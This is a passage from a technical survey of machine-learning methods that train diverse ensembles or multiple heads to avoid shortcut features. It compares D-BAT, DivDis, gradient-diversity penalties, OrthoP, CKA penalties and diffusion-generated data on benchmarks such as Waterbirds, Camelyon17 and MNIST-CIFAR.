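The example also gives the second model only two features to choose from. Photographs contain many more, and a network can combine them in ways that fit the labels and keep the penalty low without using the bird. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the second model finds the intended feature.

### Accuracy

Pagliardini and colleagues tested ensembles of two on six datasets. In one set of experiments, the disagreement data came from the same distribution as the test images. In the other, they came from somewhere else, which is more realistic when engineers do not know exactly where people will use the model. The table gives the test accuracy of the better member under ordinary training and under D-BAT:

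| Dataset | Ordinary → D-BAT (%), disagreement data like the test data | Ordinary → D-BAT (%), other disagreement data |
|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST | 12.3 → 90.2 | 27.1 → 90.1 |
| Digit paired with coat or dress | 52.9 → 94.8 | 52.9 → 89.0 |
| Digit paired with car or truck (MNIST-CIFAR) | 50.0 → 73.3 | 50.0 → 58.0 |
| Waterbirds | 86.0 → 88.7 | not tested |
| Office-Home | 50.4 → 51.1 | 51.7 → 51.7 |
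| Camelyon17 | 80.3 → 93.1 | 80.3 → 88.8 |

The first three datasets have completely correlated shortcuts, and ordinary training scored close to chance on them. The researchers used only the digits 0 to 4 for the 27.1% result, so chance was 20% instead of 10%. Only the intended feature determines the label in these tests, so the gains are direct evidence that one of D-BAT's members learned to use it.

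Its success depended on the images in the disagreement data. On MNIST-CIFAR, accuracy rose to 73.3% when that data paired the same digits with cars and trucks at random. It reached only 58.0%, eight points above guessing, when the photographs showed frogs, cats and other things that never appear in training. The same change mattered much less for clothing, where accuracy fell from 94.8% to 89.0%. On Colored-MNIST, randomly coloured digits from 5 to 9 were enough to teach a network the shapes of the digits from 0 to 4. Disagreement data can therefore help even when it contains none of the training classes, but the benefit is unreliable when the intended feature is hard to learn.

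Accuracy on Waterbirds improved by 2.7 points. The paper reports accuracy over the whole test set, half of which is minority images. If accuracy on the majority images stayed the same, accuracy on the minority images rose by 5.4 points. The change in the worst group could have been larger or smaller, because waterbirds on land make up only 11% of the test set. The training data contained the usual 240 minority images, so this was an easier problem than Waterbirds-CC.

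Office-Home has photographs and drawings of 65 kinds of everyday object. The networks trained on product pictures and clip art and were tested on ordinary photographs. Nobody has identified one dominant shortcut in this dataset, and D-BAT made almost no difference to single models. On Camelyon17, where hospitals differ in how they stain their slides, D-BAT's gain was 12.8 points with unlabelled patches from the test hospital and 8.5 with patches from another hospital.

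Averaging D-BAT's two members was often less accurate than using the better one alone. On Camelyon17, the average scored 91.9% and 85.9% in the two settings, compared with 93.1% and 88.8% for the better member. On Waterbirds, it scored 87.5%, compared with 88.7%. If one member still follows a shortcut, averaging brings back some of its errors. On Office-Home, the average beat the better member by 1.6 points in one setting and 2.8 in the other, but ordinary ensembles gained about as much from averaging. D-BAT's ensembles remained more accurate than ordinary ones on Waterbirds and Office-Home with up to five members.

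### Choosing the better member

The accuracies in the table depend on knowing which member is better. Under complete correlation, both members fit the training data, so held-out examples from the same source cannot show which one to choose. Pagliardini and colleagues chose the member with the higher accuracy on labelled validation data from outside the training distribution. For the three constructed datasets, the validation images had random colours or digits, as the test images did. The Waterbirds validation set is balanced, like its test set. The Office-Home validation images were ordinary photographs, like the test images, and the Camelyon17 ones came from a hospital that supplied no training data.

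On the three natural datasets, the researchers also used labelled validation data to choose $\alpha$, picking the value with the best average accuracy across both members. In the Waterbirds experiments, the disagreement images also came from the validation set.

The results therefore don't demonstrate that unlabelled data alone can overcome a shortcut. Training with unlabelled images produced a member that used the intended feature, but the researchers identified it using labelled images that broke the correlation. An engineer who has such labels could also use them to refit the last layer of an ordinary network, which greatly raised worst-group accuracy in Vasudeva and colleagues' experiment. The comparison with ordinary training is fair in one respect, because the researchers selected the better of two ordinary networks by the same rule. But if both ordinary networks follow the shortcut,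 this selection can't find one that uses the intended feature.

### Disagreeing without learning a new feature

Pagliardini and colleagues identify the method's main weakness, which is that the second member can satisfy the penalty by telling the two datasets apart, if that is easier than learning another feature. Suppose the disagreement photographs are slightly sharper than the training photographs. A network could then learn to follow the background in blurred photographs and give the opposite answer in sharp ones. It would fit all of the Waterbirds-CC training labels and contradict the first member on every disagreement image without using the bird. On sharp test photographs split evenly between backgrounds, it would be right about every minority image and wrong about every majority image, for 50% accuracy. The ensemble's uncertainty would be high on all of them.

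This may be part of the reason for the weak MNIST-CIFAR result with unfamiliar photographs. Detecting that a photograph shows neither a car nor a truck may be easier for a network than learning to distinguish cars from trucks. The researchers did not test this explanation, and the good result with unfamiliar clothing shows that unfamiliar images do not always cause the problem.

Larger networks can find such tricks more easily. The researchers give this as one reason they needed values of $\alpha$ ranging from 1 down to $10^{-6}$. The other reason is that the disagreement data resemble the training data more closely in some tasks than in others. If the first member is already right about most of the disagreement images, a strong penalty forces the second to be wrong about them. The best values were $10^{-4}$ for Waterbirds, $10^{-5}$ for Office-Home and $10^{-6}$ for Camelyon17, so a value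 tuned for one task may not suit another.

These reasons explain why a small weight might be best, but not how one this small could raise accuracy on Camelyon17 by 12.8 points. The slope of the penalty with respect to the network's logit is never more than 1. At $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, an unlabelled image therefore contributes a gradient of at most one millionth, while a training image that the network classifies correctly with 90% confidence contributes a gradient of 0.1, at least 100,000 times as much. Only training images that the network already fits almost perfectly would have gradients as small as the penalty's.

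The unlabelled images may have helped in some way other than through the penalty. The ResNet-50 used for Camelyon17 rescales its internal signals using running averages over the images it processes during training. If those averages included patches from the new hospital, the network may have adjusted to the new stain without learning a different feature. Training a second member on the same images with $\alpha$ set to zero would test this. The constructed datasets do not raise this doubt, because accuracy well above chance on them requires the intended feature.

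## DivDis: training statistically independent heads and choosing among them

DivDis (Diversify and Disambiguate), by Lee and colleagues, appeared in the same year as D-BAT. Unlike D-BAT, it trains all the members at once, as output layers of one shared network, and trains them to give statistically independent rather than opposite answers on the unlabelled inputs. The method also includes a step for choosing a member, which uses a small number of additional labels.

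### Near-optimal functions

The method starts from the set of predictors that do well on the training distribution,

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le \varepsilon\},$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ contains every function the network can represent and $L(f)$ is the expected loss of $f$. Suppose the loss is simply the error rate. Wherever two functions in this set give different answers, at least one of them is wrong, so they can differ on at most a share $2\varepsilon$ of inputs from the training distribution. If both are 99% accurate, that is 2%. This is why held-out examples from the same source cannot settle which function to prefer, however many there are.

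Lee and colleagues count two functions as the same if they give the same answer on every input in the unlabelled dataset. With $n$ inputs and two labels, there are at most $2^n$ different functions. For Waterbirds-CC, the unlabelled data are the 1,199 images of the Waterbirds validation set, which allow up to about $10^{361}$ functions.

DivDis trains a few functions, usually two, whose answers on the unlabelled inputs are as unrelated as possible. On a simple problem with points on a plane, twenty linear heads together covered the whole range of straight boundaries that fit the training data. Two heads on a deep network cannot come close to that coverage, so the method relies on training to find the useful ones among the $10^{361}$ patterns instead of listing them all.

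### One network, several heads

The shared network turns an image into a list of features, and each head is a linear classifier that turns those features into probabilities. Extra heads add few weights. In one of Lee and colleagues' smaller networks, which had about 3,400 weights, each additional head added 34. A training step takes about twice as long as an ordinary one, because the network processes a batch of unlabelled images as well as a labelled batch.

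Sharing a network is a possible drawback because no head can use a feature that the network fails to compute, though often this is not a problem. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with no minority images, starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but the background overrode this in its predictions. On MNIST-CIFAR under complete correlation, however, they could not recover the photograph's class accurately from the network's features. DivDis trains the shared network along with the heads, so its loss can encourage the network to compute a feature that ordinary training would neglect.

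For heads $f_1, \dots, f_N$, the loss is

$$\sum_i \ell(f_i) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i \ne j} I(f_i, f_j) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar{p}_i \,\|\, p_0).$$

The label term $\ell(f_i)$ is the usual classification loss on the training data. The independence term $I(f_i, f_j)$ is the mutual information between two heads' predictions across the unlabelled inputs. The proportion term compares $\bar{p}_i$, the head's average prediction over the unlabelled inputs, with $p_0$, the label proportions the engineer expects there. The coefficients $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the last two terms.

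To calculate the independence term, the algorithm multiplies the probability that head $i$ gives to label $a$ by the probability that head $j$ gives to label $b$, and averages the product over the batch. Call this average $p_{ij}(a,b)$. Then

$$I(f_i, f_j) = \sum_{a,b} p_{ij}(a,b)\,\ln\frac{p_{ij}(a,b)}{\bar{p}_i(a)\,\bar{p}_j(b)}.$$

The independence term is a mutual information that is zero when one head's answer on an image gives no information about the other head's answer. It is computed over many inputs together, and training tries to make it low. The disagreement measure used for deep ensembles is also a mutual information, but it is computed for a single input, and a high value means that the members disagree.

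A head could make the independence term zero by predicting "landbird" for every unlabelled image, because a constant answer carries no information. The proportion term penalises this, but a head could still satisfy both terms by giving "landbird" a probability of 0.77 on every unlabelled image. Its predictions would match the proportions in the Waterbirds-CC training data and be independent of any other head's. To fit the training labels as well, the head would have to distinguish training images from unlabelled ones, which D-BAT's members can also do. But unlike D-BAT's penalty, the independence term does not favour a confident contradiction over an undecided answer.

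Lee and colleagues treat the proportion term as optional. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC from 77.5% to 82.4%, though results without it varied considerably between runs. The term may help there by favoring the intended feature, which is unrelated to constant answers. According to the group sizes in *Mind the GAP*, landbirds make up 77% of the Waterbirds-CC training images and 78% of the validation images, but only 50% of the validation images have land backgrounds. If $p_0$ is set to the training proportions, a bird head matches it almost exactly, while a background head is penalized by 0.17 nats (one bit is 0.69 nats).

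### Independence or opposition

Lee and colleagues chose independence because a function and its exact opposite rely on the same feature. Take one image from each Waterbirds group, and suppose the first head answers according to the background. The table gives three possible second heads, with L for "landbird" and W for "waterbird":

| Image | First head | Identical head | Opposite head | Bird head |
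|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | L | L | W | L |
| Landbird on water | W | W | L | L |
| Waterbird on land | L | L | W | W |
| Waterbird on water | W | W | L | W |
| Agreement with first head | | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Mutual information (nats) | | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

The identical and opposite heads both have the highest possible mutual information with the first head, because its answer determines theirs. The bird head agrees with the first head on half of the images, so the first head's answer doesn't help predict the bird head's. The independence term therefore favours the bird head, while D-BAT's penalty would favour the opposite head, which is wrong about both majority images.

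Pagliardini and colleagues object that mutual information is the wrong measure of diversity, since two models that contradict each other everywhere score as having no diversity. They tested this on a problem like the one Lee and colleagues had used. The training points lie in two diagonally opposite quarters of a square, so a horizontal boundary and a vertical one both separate the classes, and the vertical one is correct. They fixed the first classifier's boundary as horizontal and drew the unlabelled points only from the other two quarters. Maximizing disagreement with the first classifier gave the correct vertical boundary, while minimizing mutual information gave a diagonal one that misclassified half of the unlabelled points.

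This result depends on where the unlabelled data come from. In the missing quarters, the shortcut always gives the wrong label, so the correct classifier disagrees with the first one everywhere. Lee and colleagues drew unlabelled points from all four quarters, where the correct classifier agrees with the first on half of them. Neither measure is right in general, since Benoit and colleagues proved for this problem that opposition finds the correct boundary when the unlabelled data have a spurious ratio of 0, and independence finds it when the ratio is 0.5.

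A second, practical objection is that mutual information must be estimated from a batch of answers, and a small batch estimates it badly, whereas D-BAT can calculate its penalty one image at a time. For two unrelated but confident heads, the estimate from a batch of 16 images would be about 0.03 nats by chance. This error is small compared with the maximum of 0.69 nats and shrinks as the batch grows, so the problem seems minor for two labels.

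### Choosing a head

In binary classification, exactly one of two heads is right on any input where they disagree. On all other inputs they are both right or both wrong, so only labels for inputs where they disagree can help to choose between them.

Lee and colleagues' preferred strategy, active querying, ranks the unlabelled inputs by the distance between the heads' predictions, summed over all pairs of heads. A person labels the top few, and the most accurate head on those inputs becomes the final model. Most experiments used 16 labels. On MNIST-CIFAR, a single label was enough to identify the better head.

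Labelling random inputs instead wastes some effort on images where the heads agree, and on MNIST-CIFAR it took about 32 labels to choose a head reliably. But people can label the images in advance, because the choice of images does not depend on the trained heads.

A user can also choose a head without new labels by using Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the image regions that most influenced a prediction. Lee and colleagues applied it to an MNIST-CIFAR training image that both heads labelled the same way. One head's map highlighted the digit and the other's highlighted the photograph, so anyone who knew that the photograph defined the label could pick the right head. This works only if the features occupy different parts of the image, so a heat map would not help much to distinguish a head that relies on a digit's colour from one that relies on its shape.

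Lee and colleagues also derived the number of random labels that is enough to choose the best of $N$ heads with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$m = \frac{2(\ln 2N - \ln \delta)}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best. The choice is certain to be right if every head's measured error rate is within $\Delta/2$ of its true one. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of random draws can stray from its expected value, each head misses this target with probability at most $2e^{-m\Delta^2/2}$. The chance that any of them misses is at most $N$ times as large, and setting that equal to $\delta$ gives the formula.

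Suppose a perfect bird head competes with a background head that is wrong on half of the images, so $\Delta$ is 0.5. For a 95% chance of choosing correctly, the bound requires 36 labels. Five random labels would include at least one minority image 97% of the time, and one minority image is enough to identify the better head. The bound is loose because it allows for the worst-case arrangement of each head's errors. It depends much more on the gap between heads than on their number. With the same gap, 100 heads would need 67 labels, but two heads with a gap of 0.1 would need 877. The bound does not cover active querying, which picks extreme inputs instead of random ones.

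### Accuracy under complete correlation

On Waterbirds-CC, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary two-member ensemble. Lee and colleagues also applied DivDis's selection step to the ordinary ensemble, which raised its accuracy only to 36.0%, so nearly all of DivDis's advantage came from training the heads to differ.

They ran similar tests on other datasets. CelebA-CC has several versions, which pair different facial attributes instead of hair colour and gender. MultiNLI-CC is a text dataset in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut is the presence of words such as "never".

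| Dataset | Label | Shortcut | Ordinary network, worst group (%) | DivDis, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | type of bird | background | 7.0 | 82.4 |
| CelebA-CC-1 | mouth slightly open | lipstick | 57.0 | 85.6 |
| CelebA-CC-2 | attractive | smiling | 41.1 | 68.5 |
| CelebA-CC-3 | wavy hair | high cheekbones | 71.9 | 67.1 |
| CelebA-CC-4 | heavy make-up | big lips | 23.0 | 73.5 |
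| MultiNLI-CC | relation between sentences | negation words | 22.8 | 71.5 |

Baseline scores on Waterbirds-CC vary widely. A single ordinary network scored 7.0% here, the ordinary ensemble scored 34.8%, and Kirichenko and colleagues' network scored 38.4% on their own version of the data. DivDis scored far higher than all three, so it beats the baseline whichever figure is used. It did worse than ordinary training in only one row, where the ordinary network already scored 71.9% and so probably made considerable use of the intended feature.

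Lee and colleagues also compared how many labels from the new setting DivDis and two rival methods needed on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC. One rival added labelled minority images to the training set. The other, Deep Feature Reweighting by Kirichenko and colleagues, trains an ordinary network and then refits its last layer on a small set of images balanced across the groups. DivDis did better with 4 labels than either rival did with 128. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because only DivDis also trained on the unlabelled images. Still, unlabelled images are usually much cheaper than labelled ones, and a few labels can be used to choose between two heads far more reliably than to set all the weights of a new layer.

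DivDis worked less well when there were several shortcuts and some were harder to learn than others. Lee and colleagues built images from four small pictures, each of which predicted the label perfectly in training, and tested how well the best head could use each picture alone. With four heads, the scores were 99.4% for handwritten digits, 75.1% for house numbers, 66.1% for clothing and 53.4% for photographs, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The upper bound given for photographs was 68.7%, so the networks could have learned more from them. If the photographs had been the intended feature, no head would have been much use.

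### Weaker and naturally occurring shortcuts

Most real datasets contain some minority examples, and other methods can exploit them. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes one that trains an ordinary network, gives extra weight to the training images it misclassified, and trains again. Like many such methods, it has settings that researchers usually tune by measuring worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires knowing each image's group. Lee and colleagues compared it with DivDis on the standard versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, tuning either by worst-group accuracy or by average accuracy, which needs no group labels:

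| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | Waterbirds, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Just Train Twice* | 86.7 | 62.5 | 81.1 | 40.6 |
| DivDis | 85.6 | 81.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 |

DivDis lost little on Waterbirds when the researchers tuned it without group labels. They report that accuracy on held-out training data was good enough for choosing $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. On CelebA, however, DivDis reached only 55.0%, 26 points below *Just Train Twice* with group labels.

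The group sizes suggest two reasons for the weak result. The first is that gender alone does not fit the CelebA labels. A classifier that called every woman blond and every man dark-haired would be wrong on 45% of the training photographs, mostly because many women have dark hair. A classifier that used only the background would be wrong on just 5% of the Waterbirds training images. Lee and colleagues warn that DivDis will not produce diverse heads when only one function can reach a low training loss, and on CelebA there may be no pure shortcut function for a head to learn. A network could instead rely mainly on hair and use gender to settle doubtful cases.

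The other reason is that hair colour and gender are also correlated in CelebA's validation set, which contains 2,874 blond women but only 182 blond men. If the unlabelled photographs had these proportions, a head that predicts hair colour and one that predicts gender would have a mutual information of 0.06 nats, so the independence term would push the heads away from the two features the engineer wants to separate. In the Waterbirds validation set, by contrast, bird and background are independent.

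Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on chest X-rays, where the shortcut occurs naturally. Many patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain, and a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the condition. Detection matters most for patients without a drain, who have not yet been treated. The researchers measured how often a network ranked a random X-ray showing a collapsed lung above a random one without the condition. For patients without a drain, this rose from 71.7% with ordinary training to 73.7% with DivDis, while the figure for patients with a drain stayed at about 90%. To obtain this small gain, they balanced the unlabelled images between those with and without a drain, which requires knowing about the shortcut in advance.

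The result on Camelyon17, the tumour dataset, is much stronger. DivDis reached 90.4% on the test hospital. Of five other methods that use unlabelled patches, the best scored 86.7% and the other four scored between 67.7% and 77.9%. D-BAT's gain on this dataset may have come only from exposure to a new stain. The four methods' low scores suggest that exposure alone is not enough, although only a run of DivDis without its independence term could settle this.

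### Information from outside the training data

Suppose someone wanted to classify the Waterbirds-CC photographs by background instead of by bird. The training labels and unlabelled images would stay the same. Without the proportion term, DivDis would train exactly the same heads, but the other head would now be the right one. No method that receives only these data can succeed at both tasks, however well it diversifies. Identifying the intended task requires more information, such as a label for a waterbird on land, the judgement of a person who looks at a heat map and knows what the label refers to, or an assumption about how common landbirds are in the new setting.

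Selection can require very little outside information, since a single yes-or-no answer is enough to choose between two heads. But as Benoit and colleagues point out, selection cannot recover a hypothesis that none of the trained heads represents.

Later work by some of the same researchers shows this limit in practice. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, introduced HyRe, which uses a weighted average of 100 heads instead of choosing one. Each head's weight is proportional to $e^{-k}$, where $k$ is its number of mistakes on a few labelled examples, so a head with two mistakes counts about 400 times as much as one with eight. HyRe adds the output of a fixed random network to each head, rather than using a loss that makes the heads differ on unlabelled inputs. On Camelyon17, reweighting raised accuracy from 71.5% to 75.2%, but this gain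 is within the variation between runs, and DivDis reached 90.4%. On four other datasets with shifts between training and test data, reweighting did not improve on a plain average of the heads. The researchers suggest that the right behaviour may have been outside the range that the heads covered.

HyRe worked better for reward models, where people's preferences differ and different heads can capture different preferences. Even there, labeling the examples on which the heads disagreed most brought little benefit. After 40 labels, accuracy was 89.0%, compared with 88.8% for random examples. DivDis gained much more from active querying on MNIST-CIFAR, probably because its two heads relied on different halves of the image, so one well-chosen label could distinguish between them.

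## Creating diversity without unlabelled data from the new setting

D-BAT and DivDis both need unlabelled images that combine the shortcut and the intended feature in new ways. Someone building a bird classifier may have no photographs of waterbirds on land, or may not know that they matter. Other methods use only the labelled training set to try to make members differ. Some encourage differences in how members respond to their inputs, or in their weights and internal features. Others make members disagree about images from a generator or from the training set itself. All of these methods, like DivDis, rely on someone with outside information to choose between members.

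### Different input gradients

Members that fit the same labels give nearly the same answers on the training images, so those answers reveal little about which features each member uses. *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (2020) showed that members that differ on the training set may still agree after a mild shift in the data. It proposed training members to extrapolate differently around each training example. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) used a similar approach against shortcuts.

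They compared members by their input gradients, which measure how much a small change to each part of the input would change the output. Near a training example $x$, a member's output is approximately

$$g(x+\Delta) \approx g(x) + \Delta\cdot\nabla g(x).$$

The label fixes the first term, so it is about the same for every member. If the gradients differ, the members' answers will move apart as inputs become less like the training data. For members $g_1, \dots, g_n$ and training examples $x_k$, the loss is

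$$\sum_i \ell(g_i) + \lambda \sum_{i \ne j}\sum_k \nabla g_i(x_k)\cdot\nabla g_j(x_k),$$

where each gradient is that of the member's highest score. The penalty is large when two members respond to the same parts of an input in the same way.

In the linear example, the gradient of the logit is the pair of weights. If two ordinary members both have weights $(3, 1.5)$, the dot product of their gradients is 11.25. Members with weights $(3.75, 0)$ and $(0, 7.5)$ fit the training data equally well, with a logit of 7.5 each, but their dot product is 0. On a minority input, their logits for the true label are $-7.5$ and $7.5$, so they confidently predict opposite labels. In a deep network, penalizing similar weights would be less reliable than penalizing similar gradients, because two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order.

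Teney and colleagues tested the penalty on four-picture collages like those used for DivDis, in which a digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph all predicted the label in training. In each of four test sets, only one picture still did, and the other three were random. The table gives the accuracy of the best network in each collection on each test:

| Accuracy (%) | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
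|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary networks | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| 8 networks with the penalty | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 |
| 32 networks with the penalty | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 96 networks with the penalty | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 |
| Trained with only that picture informative | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |

All 32 ordinary networks used only the digit. Penalising large logits, which had restored the curved boundary in Pezeshki and colleagues' experiment, made no difference here. With the gradient penalty, networks specialised, and a network that did well on one picture usually scored about 50% on the others. More networks learned to use the digit or the clothing than the harder pictures, which is partly why a large collection helped, though increasing it from 32 to 96 networks made little difference for photographs. Even the collection of 8 did slightly better on photographs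 than DivDis's best head, although DivDis also had unlabelled images.

The networks in this experiment had only two hidden layers of 16 units, and 96 of them could train together on a laptop. For larger images, the researchers trained only a small classifier for each member, on top of a shared pretrained feature extractor.

Teney and colleagues found it essential to train the members together. When they trained them one after another, each new network differed only marginally from the last, for example by using another pixel of the same digit. Pagliardini and colleagues, in contrast, found simultaneous training unstable with D-BAT. This may be because Teney's method penalizes similar gradients, while D-BAT penalizes matching predictions. Using a new pixel is enough to change a network's gradient, but not to make the network contradict an earlier one about a whole digit.

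The gains on natural photographs were much smaller. In one dataset, the training images show six activities, each in a typical place, such as climbing on rock, and the test images show the same activities elsewhere, such as climbing on ice. With 64 members, the diversity penalty raised the accuracy of the combined prediction from 63.1% to 66.1%, and that of the best member from 64.9% to 67.1%. But a penalty on large logits, which does not make members differ, gave 65.2% and 67.0%, so most of the improvement did not require diversity. The researchers also used the test images to choose the strength of each penalty, because they found no reliable way to set it otherwise.

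On PACS, a collection of pictures in four styles, the best of 64 members improved from 82.9% to 84.2% on average, and the ensemble from 82.0% to 82.5%. Picking the best of 64 networks by test accuracy could favor a lucky one, so Teney and colleagues tested the members they had picked using PACS paintings on a separate photograph collection. There, a measure of how reliably a network ranked pictures of horses and people above other pictures rose from 74.6% to 79.7%, so the selected member seems to have learned something more general.

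### Removing directions that earlier networks used

A more direct approach is to remove whatever the first network relied on and train a second network on the rest. Morwani and colleagues call their version OrthoP. They trained small networks on the 2,048 features that a pretrained network computes from each photograph. On Waterbirds, one such network depended almost entirely on three directions in that feature space. When they replaced everything outside those directions with values from another image, its accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 91.5%.

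OrthoP finds the main directions in the first network's input weights and removes them from the data. If $P$ projects an input $x$ onto those directions, the second network trains on $x - Px$ with the same labels. Morwani and colleagues proved that this works for the artificial data in their simplicity-bias theorem. On that data, the first network uses only the easy coordinate of the input, so OrthoP sets that coordinate to zero in every example, and the second network has to use the others.

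The proof depends on the first network using the easy feature alone. In the linear example, every training input lies along the direction $(2, 1)$, and so do the weights of an ordinary member. Removing that direction would turn every training input into zero, so the second member would have nothing to learn from. A first network that uses both the bird and the background could cause a milder version of this problem, because OrthoP would also remove part of the intended feature.

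The researchers measured diversity as the share of the more accurate network's mistakes that the other network avoided. On Waterbirds, the share was 2.9% for two networks with different seeds and 14.5% with OrthoP. On a two-class set of ImageNet photographs, it rose from 3.9% to 21.2%. Even with OrthoP, the networks therefore shared most of these mistakes. OrthoP pairs were more accurate than ordinary pairs when the researchers added random noise to the features, but noise affects the bird and the background alike, so worst-group accuracy would be a better test of whether the second network relied on the bird.

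David Yunis's doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, applies the same principle to every layer. Training proceeds in rounds. At the end of a round, Yunis takes from each weight matrix the three input directions that it amplifies most (its top singular vectors) and adds them to a growing list, $V$. The next round starts with new random weights, and each update to a weight matrix $W$ becomes

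$$\nabla W \leftarrow \nabla W\,(I - VV^{\top}),$$

which removes every listed direction. The same projection applies to the weights themselves.

Yunis tested this on MNIST-CIFAR with a four-layer network. In the early rounds, swapping the digit for one from the other class caused nearly 100% error, and swapping the photograph had no effect. In the late rounds, swapping the digit hardly mattered, while swapping the photograph caused more than 70% error. The later networks had mostly switched to using the photographs, without any unlabelled data to disagree on. They also made more errors on ordinary validation images, because the photographs are harder to classify.

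The switch took many rounds. The first network detected whole digits, and later ones used finer and finer strokes, then the photographs only when little of the digit remained usable. The background of a natural photograph contains colour, texture and layout, so exhausting it could take even longer. The projection also has to account for the structure of each matrix. When Yunis treated the weights as one long list of numbers, the networks never learned the photographs, probably because almost any solution can meet a single constraint in so many dimensions. Networks trained with the Muon optimiser did not learn the photographs either.

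### Different internal representations

The method failed to create more diversity in larger networks. Yunis trained ensembles of ten standard image networks on reduced-size ImageNet photographs, then joined the members' internal features and fitted a linear classifier to them on CIFAR-100:

| Features from | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|
| One network, four times as wide | 25.1 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 29.8 |
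| Ensemble with earlier directions removed | 30.4 |
| Ensemble with dissimilar representations | 35.7 |

Removing directions added almost nothing beyond the effect of using different seeds. The thesis suggests that the new networks learned the same features again with their units in a different order, which satisfies the constraint without changing what the network detects.

The last row uses a penalty that reordering cannot satisfy. Suppose two networks process the same batch of images, and the rows of $X$ and $Y$ hold their centred internal features for each image. The entries of $XX^{\top}$ then give the similarity between every pair of images according to one network, and those of $YY^{\top}$ give it according to the other. Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) compares the two patterns:

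$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^{\top}, YY^{\top}\rangle}{\|XX^{\top}\|\,\|YY^{\top}\|}.$$

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is 1 when two networks represent the same images as similar, regardless of the order of their units. Yunis trained the members in sequence and, at each step, penalised the new member's CKA with one randomly chosen earlier member. This raised accuracy by about six percentage points over the ordinary ensemble.

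The gain shows that the members' features together contained more information useful for a new, labelled task, but not that the members' own predictions differed or that any member had avoided a shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues found that an ordinary network can represent a bird well and still base its prediction on the background, so members with different representations may still make the same predictions.

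The CKA penalty did not help language models. Yunis trained ensembles of six small models on simple stories and tested them on an encyclopedia written in simple English. The ordinary ensemble had a loss of 7.68, with a variation of 0.02, and ensembles trained with five versions of the penalty had losses between 7.69 and 7.72. The penalty made the models' representations dissimilar, but the gradients of their word-prediction losses stayed as similar as before. Yunis infers that the models satisfied the penalty without changing how they predicted words, perhaps because language leaves a model less spare capacity than image classification does.

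Methods that acted on the members' outputs instead did not help. Yunis tried rewarding members for predicting different words, and giving extra weight to words that an earlier member had predicted badly or with little confidence. The losses were between 7.65 and 7.69, too close to the ordinary ensemble's to count as an improvement. One difficulty is that rewarding difference does not distinguish predictions that are better than an earlier member's from those that are worse. Ordinary ensembles did outperform a single wider model on the encyclopedia text, so different seeds alone gave the members some useful variety.

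### Generated images

Another option is to keep the disagreement losses and generate the images they need. Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues did this with diffusion models in *Mitigating Biases with Diverse Ensembles and Diffusion Models* (2023). A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and makes a new image by starting with pure noise and removing it step by step.

The experiments used two training sets in which several features all predicted the label perfectly. In the drawings of simple objects, these features were colour, orientation, size and shape. In the photographs of faces, they were ethnicity, gender and age. The diffusion models were trained only on these images, yet some of the drawings they generated combined a shape from the training set with a colour it had never had there.

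The diffusion model produced fewer new combinations of features the longer it trained. Scimeca and colleagues counted them with a classifier trained on drawings with every combination. Very early in training, the model produced many new combinations, but the images were poor. Later, the images looked right and some combinations were still new. With further training, the images became nearly perfect and new combinations became much rarer. The researchers stopped training in the middle stage, after 100 passes through the drawings and 800 through the faces.

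Scimeca and colleagues leave the cause open. The model may learn what each feature looks like before it learns which features go together, which would fit these stages. The new combinations would then be useful mistakes. A perfect generator would reproduce the training distribution, including its complete correlation, so a generator that becomes too accurate stops producing new combinations. It is difficult to tell when to stop training without a classifier that already recognises each feature separately, so they suggest monitoring the diversity and validation accuracy of the resulting ensemble instead.

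They trained ensembles of 100 networks with five different diversity losses, using either generated images or real images with new combinations as disagreement data. By the losses' own measures of diversity, the two sources were almost always within 5% of each other. The comparison is less favourable if we count the networks that changed feature. Without a diversity loss, all 100 networks relied on ethnicity in the face photographs, and their average accuracy on familiar faces was 92.0%. With each loss, the results were:

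| Diversity loss | Networks relying on another feature: real images (%) | Generated images (%) | Accuracy on familiar faces: real images (%) | Generated images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence (from DivDis) | 6 | 2 | 85.9 | 82.6 |
| Cross-entropy between members | 29 | 6 | 86.5 | 83.6 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 24 | 6 | 81.8 | 83.7 |
| Absolute distance from the average | 38 | 23 | 84.7 | 81.6 |
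| Squared distance from the average | 37 | 17 | 79.8 | 75.7 |

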